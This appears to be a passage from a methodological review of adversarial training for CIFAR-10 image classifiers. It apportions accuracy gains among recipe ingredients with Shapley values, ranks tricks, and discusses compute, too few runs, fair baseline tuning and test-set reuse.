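Pang and colleagues tested four combinations of tricks on WRN-34-10, and all four scored below the sum of the separate effects, by 0.24 to 1.15 points. The combinations paired the Softplus activation with two strengths of label smoothing, each with and without evaluation-mode batch normalisation during the attack. Pang and colleagues call the improvements "not ideally additive". One possible reason is that the tricks overlap. Another is that the separate gains were partly luck, which a new run would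 not repeat. The four shortfalls share the same baseline and single-trick runs, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent results.

Adding the ingredients' separate effects therefore gives a reasonable first guess of the 2020 recipe's total gain, but this is not a general rule. In DeepMind's experiment, CutMix and weight averaging together gained about four points more than the sum of their separate effects. CutMix and generated images together gain less than the sum of theirs.

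### Credit that depends on the order

The last step, from 57.14% to 64.20%, adds only two ingredients, CutMix and generated images. Rebuffi and colleagues report 60.07% with CutMix alone and 63.58% with generated images alone. CutMix therefore contributes 2.93 points if added first and 0.62 if added second, while generated images contribute 6.44 points if added first and 4.13 if added second. The data provide no basis for choosing one order over the other.

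The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit, avoids the choice by averaging over all orders. For two ingredients A and B, with R for robust accuracy, the credit of A is

φ(A) = ½ [ R(A only) − R(neither) ] + ½ [ R(A and B) − R(B only) ]

The credit for CutMix is (2.93 + 0.62) / 2, or about 1.8 points, and the credit for generated images is (6.44 + 4.13) / 2, or about 5.3 points. The credits always sum to the total gain, and an ingredient that never changes the score gets zero credit. If all four scores vary by 0.3 points between runs, each credit has a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

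Rebuffi and colleagues tested the same four combinations on a smaller network and under a Euclidean limit, so the calculation can be repeated. Each pair of figures gives the gain from adding the ingredient first and from adding it second.

| Network and limit | Total gain | CutMix, first / second | Generated images, first / second | Credit of CutMix | Credit of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
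| WRN-70-16, per pixel value | 7.06 | 2.93 / 0.62 | 6.44 / 4.13 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| WRN-28-10, per pixel value | 6.29 | 3.06 / 0.00 | 6.29 / 3.23 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| WRN-70-16, Euclidean | 5.88 | 2.16 / 2.07 | 3.81 / 3.72 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| WRN-28-10, Euclidean | 6.13 | 3.56 / 1.32 | 4.81 / 2.57 | 2.4 | 3.7 |

CutMix accounts for about a quarter of the gain in robust accuracy under the per-pixel limit and more than a third under the Euclidean one. On the large network with the Euclidean limit, the order in which the two ingredients are added makes almost no difference, because their separate effects sum to within 0.1 points of the combined gain. The division also depends on whether robust or clean accuracy is measured. For clean accuracy on WRN-70-16 with the per-pixel limit, CutMix accounts for 1.8 of the 3.25 points gained and generated images for 1.5.

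An ingredient's Shapley value does not predict the effect of removing it from the full recipe. On WRN-28-10 with the per-pixel limit, CutMix has a Shapley value of 1.5 points, yet dropping it does not lower the score. When half a million web photographs replace the generated images, its value is still 1.0 points, although dropping it raises the score by 0.99. Shapley values are more useful for describing how a field made progress than for deciding what to include in a recipe.

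The credit each ingredient gets also depends on what the baseline already contains. The 57.14% model uses weight averaging, and CutMix helped on the Wide ResNet only with averaging. Counting averaging as a third ingredient would move some of CutMix's credit to it, but this would require results for eight combinations instead of four, and nobody has published all eight.

### Which ingredients mattered most

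The table ranks the ingredients by their largest effect in a controlled comparison on CIFAR-10, in points of robust accuracy. The ranges show how much each effect varies across networks and recipes, and are not margins of error.

| Ingredient | Measured effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images | +6.3 to +12.7 | A good diffusion model; the upper end needs 20 million images and six times as many epochs |
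| Early stopping, compared with the last checkpoint | +5.7 to +9.1 | Long training without added images |
| 500,000 web photographs | +5.9 to +8.3 | Most must show the right classes; they count as outside data |
| Weight averaging | +0.2 to +6.2 | Most with CutMix or a weak baseline, least alongside adversarial weight perturbation |
| Weight decay of 0.0005 instead of 0.0001 | +0.1 to +5.8 | Depends on the rest of the training code |
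| CutMix | +1.4 to +3.6 | With weight averaging and without added images |
| Redesigned blocks and network shape | +0.9 to +3.5 | Less with stronger training recipes |
| Ten training attack steps instead of four | +2.9 | The same with and without photographs |
| About seven times as many parameters | +2.4 to +2.9 | The same network family |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | +1.9 to +2.4 | On a small network without weight averaging |
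| TRADES | +0.9 to +1.9 | Equal weight decay and early stopping; no consistent lead on other small-image datasets |
| SiLU activation | +0.6 to +1.1 | More with photographs |
| Training limit of 9.6/255 | +0.4 to +1.0 | With the plain loss |

Ranking the ingredients by their largest effect favours those that greatly improved a poor baseline in a single experiment. Ranking them by their smallest effect would keep generated images, photographs and early stopping at the top, but attack steps and network size would rise to fourth and fifth, and weight decay would fall to last.

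The next table lists tricks that looked useful, or that many recipes include by habit, but lost their advantage in a better comparison.

| Trick | Evidence in favour | Better evidence | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up of the learning rate or the perturbation limit | Common in training recipes | 0.0 to −0.5 in twelve tests | Within noise |
| Label smoothing without added images | Up to +0.8 | −0.5 to +0.5 in a second study | Within noise |
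| Evaluation-mode batch normalisation during the attack | Up to +0.2 | Down to −0.3 on other networks | Within noise, though clean accuracy rises |
| Random conversion to greyscale | +0.7 | +0.3 with photographs; best of six colour settings | Within noise |
| MART | Level with TRADES without photographs | 1.2 below TRADES with them; one model fell from 71.08% to 60.63% under stronger attacks | Weak attack |
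| Margin loss in the training attack | +0.9 under PGD | −2.0 under AA+MT | Weak attack |
| Stopping the training attack early | Higher clean accuracy, little loss under PGD-10 | −1.9 to −2.8 under AutoAttack | Weak attack |
| Methods published after TRADES, up to late 2020 | Best one 0.3 ahead of the published TRADES model | 0.9 behind retrained TRADES | Untuned baseline |
| Adaptive weight decay | +4.8 over a tuned fixed value | 0.8 below a fixed value with a better schedule | Untuned baseline |
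| NuAT | +5.8 over plain training | −0.4 once plain training also uses averaging | Untuned baseline |

The greyscale result comes from Gowal and colleagues, who randomly turned a fifth of the training images grey and varied the strength of other colour changes. They count it as an improvement in both data settings. The 0.7-point gain would pass the threshold for a single planned comparison with their ten-run baseline, but it may not pass the stricter threshold for the best of six comparisons.

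A trick in the second table may still help, because a true gain of 0.3 points would be almost undetectable in these studies. Label smoothing, for instance, again gave a gain of about half a point when Wang and colleagues added a million generated images.

### Unequal computation and few runs

The runs behind the 2021 figures used different amounts of computation. Rebuffi and colleagues trained for 400 epochs in batches of 512 without added images, and for 800 epochs in batches of 1,024 with them. Both schedules have about 39,000 updates, but the second processes twice as many images, so it takes about twice as much computation, not counting the generator's.

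This choice is well justified because training that long without generated images lowers robust accuracy, so equal computation would have handicapped the baseline. A larger network would not have been a better use of the computation either, since going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 without added images gained 2.73 points, less than half of what generated images gained on WRN-28-10.

Computation matters more when a method is meant to reduce it, so Pan and Yao report training time and memory alongside accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they identify five methods that no other method beats on both speed and robustness. The fastest, a one-step method called FGSM-RS-CS, reached 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack after 1,824 seconds of training. Plain adversarial training with averaging reached 50.49%, which is 1.85 points higher, but took 7,027 seconds, almost four times as long.

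The compute needed for training is also the usual reason given for reporting single runs. Rebuffi and colleagues omit confidence intervals for this reason, and they point to the small spread of ten runs at two settings. They conclude that their best models are "well clear of the threshold for statistical significance". The 7.06-point total gain clears that threshold, but the 0.62 points that CutMix adds to generated images do not.

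Newer papers repeat runs more often. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) trains several models per method and compares them with a two-sided Mann–Whitney U test. This test ranks the scores of all runs together and checks whether one method's runs rank higher more often than expected by chance. It does not assume that scores follow a normal distribution. With three runs per method, however, there are only 20 equally likely ways to arrange the ranks, so the p-value is 0.10 even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With four runs per method, it can be as low as 0.03. The three runs now common in this literature are therefore too few for this test to reach the usual 5% level, although they do reveal unstable methods.

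### Tuning the baseline fairly

Researchers usually spend more time tuning their own method than the ones they compare it with. This is partly unavoidable, since nobody yet knows good settings for a new method, while an old one comes with recommended settings. But those recommendations may suit only the original code. Pang and colleagues point out that benchmarks built on released code can also underrate a method if its own developers tuned it badly. TRADES with its original weight decay was one such case.

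Pan and Yao try to solve the problem by giving every method the same schedule, weight averaging and label smoothing. They describe averaging and smoothing as "orthogonal improvements" that favour no method, which assumes that each adds the same gain to every method. But the gain from averaging depends on the rest of the training setup, so a shared recipe removes accidental differences between methods but can still change their ranking by suiting some better than others.

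An approach from 2026 gives each baseline its own recommended settings instead. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, propose a one-step training method that adjusts the size of its attack step to the curvature of the loss. Their rules for a fair comparison are unusually explicit:

- On established datasets, each baseline uses the settings its authors recommend.
- On new datasets, the search starts from those settings, and the paper reports adjustments that helped all methods.
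- Many baselines received as much search time as the new method, or more.
- The new method keeps one fixed configuration on every dataset and network.
- Most comparisons use three runs, and some datasets and networks received no further tuning for the new method.

These rules mostly favour the baselines, so a win under them is more convincing. The results on PathMNIST, a medical-image dataset that earlier work in this area had not used, still show how hard it is to make a fair comparison. The table gives mean accuracy under AutoAttack. ELLE and N-FGSM are competing one-step methods, and the methods in the last two rows use ten attack steps.

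| Method | PreActResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | WRN-28 | SENet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORA | 35.54% | 38.94% | 31.73% | 34.76% |
| ELLE | 34.60% | 36.22% | 18.64% | 39.88% |
| N-FGSM | 1.90% | 9.15% | 8.77% | 18.98% |
| Plain training with PGD-10 | 50.70% | 48.41% | 49.47% | 46.98% |
| TRADES | 48.28% | 18.64% | 38.00% | 18.64% |

An accuracy of 18.64% appears three times. It did not vary between runs and was the same on unaltered images. A network that gives every image the same label would produce this result, so TRADES probably collapsed in this way in all runs on two of the networks. On WRN-28, its accuracy was 38.00% with a standard deviation of 13.76 points, which is consistent with one collapsed run and two runs near 48%. Teymourian and colleagues kept the weight of the TRADES penalty at 6, the value recommended for CIFAR-10, in every experiment. A lower weight might have prevented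 the collapse.

ELLE's failure on WRN-28 affects the ranking of fast methods, but TRADES's failure does not, because TRADES serves only as a computationally heavy reference there. ELLE's penalty also kept a weight recommended for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and according to the paper, too high a weight can make the parameters overflow. On the other three networks, ELLE was close to SORA or ahead of it, though SORA's score on SENet-18 varied by six points between runs. The results therefore support the claim that SORA works without retuning more strongly than the claim that it is the most robust fast method when every method has good settings. The first claim may matter more to someone who wants to save computation, since a long search for settings can use more computation than the fast method saves.

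### One test set and one kind of attack

Nearly every CIFAR-10 result in this literature was measured on the same 10,000 test images. Even researchers who never tune on these images learn from published test scores which ideas to build on. Teymourian and colleagues, citing a 2026 book by Moritz Hardt, warn that repeated tuning on a few benchmarks can indirectly overfit the test data and create an illusion of progress.

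To estimate the effect roughly, suppose a group trains 150 equally good models whose test scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best would score about 0.8 points above the average. Picking the best model could therefore account for most entries in the second summary table and for small leads on a leaderboard, but not for the six-point gain from generated images. Still, comparisons between papers would be much noisier if each paper used its own private test set.

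Pan and Yao argue that very large synthetic training sets blur the boundary between training and test data, which may inflate robustness scores, and they ban generated images from their benchmark. In the strict setting, the generator has never seen the test images, so this is not leakage in the ordinary sense. However, the gain may still be specific to photographs like those in CIFAR-10. Testing the same models on newly collected photographs would help settle this.

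The last weakness is relying on a single threat model, meaning the kind and size of change that the attacker may make. A common limit makes hundreds of papers comparable, and broad conclusions often hold under other limits. Gowal and colleagues applied their 2020 recipe to the Euclidean limit without retuning and raised the best score for models trained without extra data from 69.24% to 74.50%. The division of credit among ingredients carries over less well, since CutMix accounts for a larger share of the gain under the Euclidean limit.

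Even within one threat model, a score describes only the attacks that the evaluators tried. *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, which uses inputs from a procedural generator instead of small pixel changes, therefore claims only that one method does better than another under a particular search procedure. It applies that procedure to every model and gives the search a larger budget than the training attack had. It also proposes comparing how quickly each method's worst case grows as the attack becomes stronger. For CIFAR-10, that would mean dividing the gain among the ingredients at several perturbation limits instead of only at 8/255.
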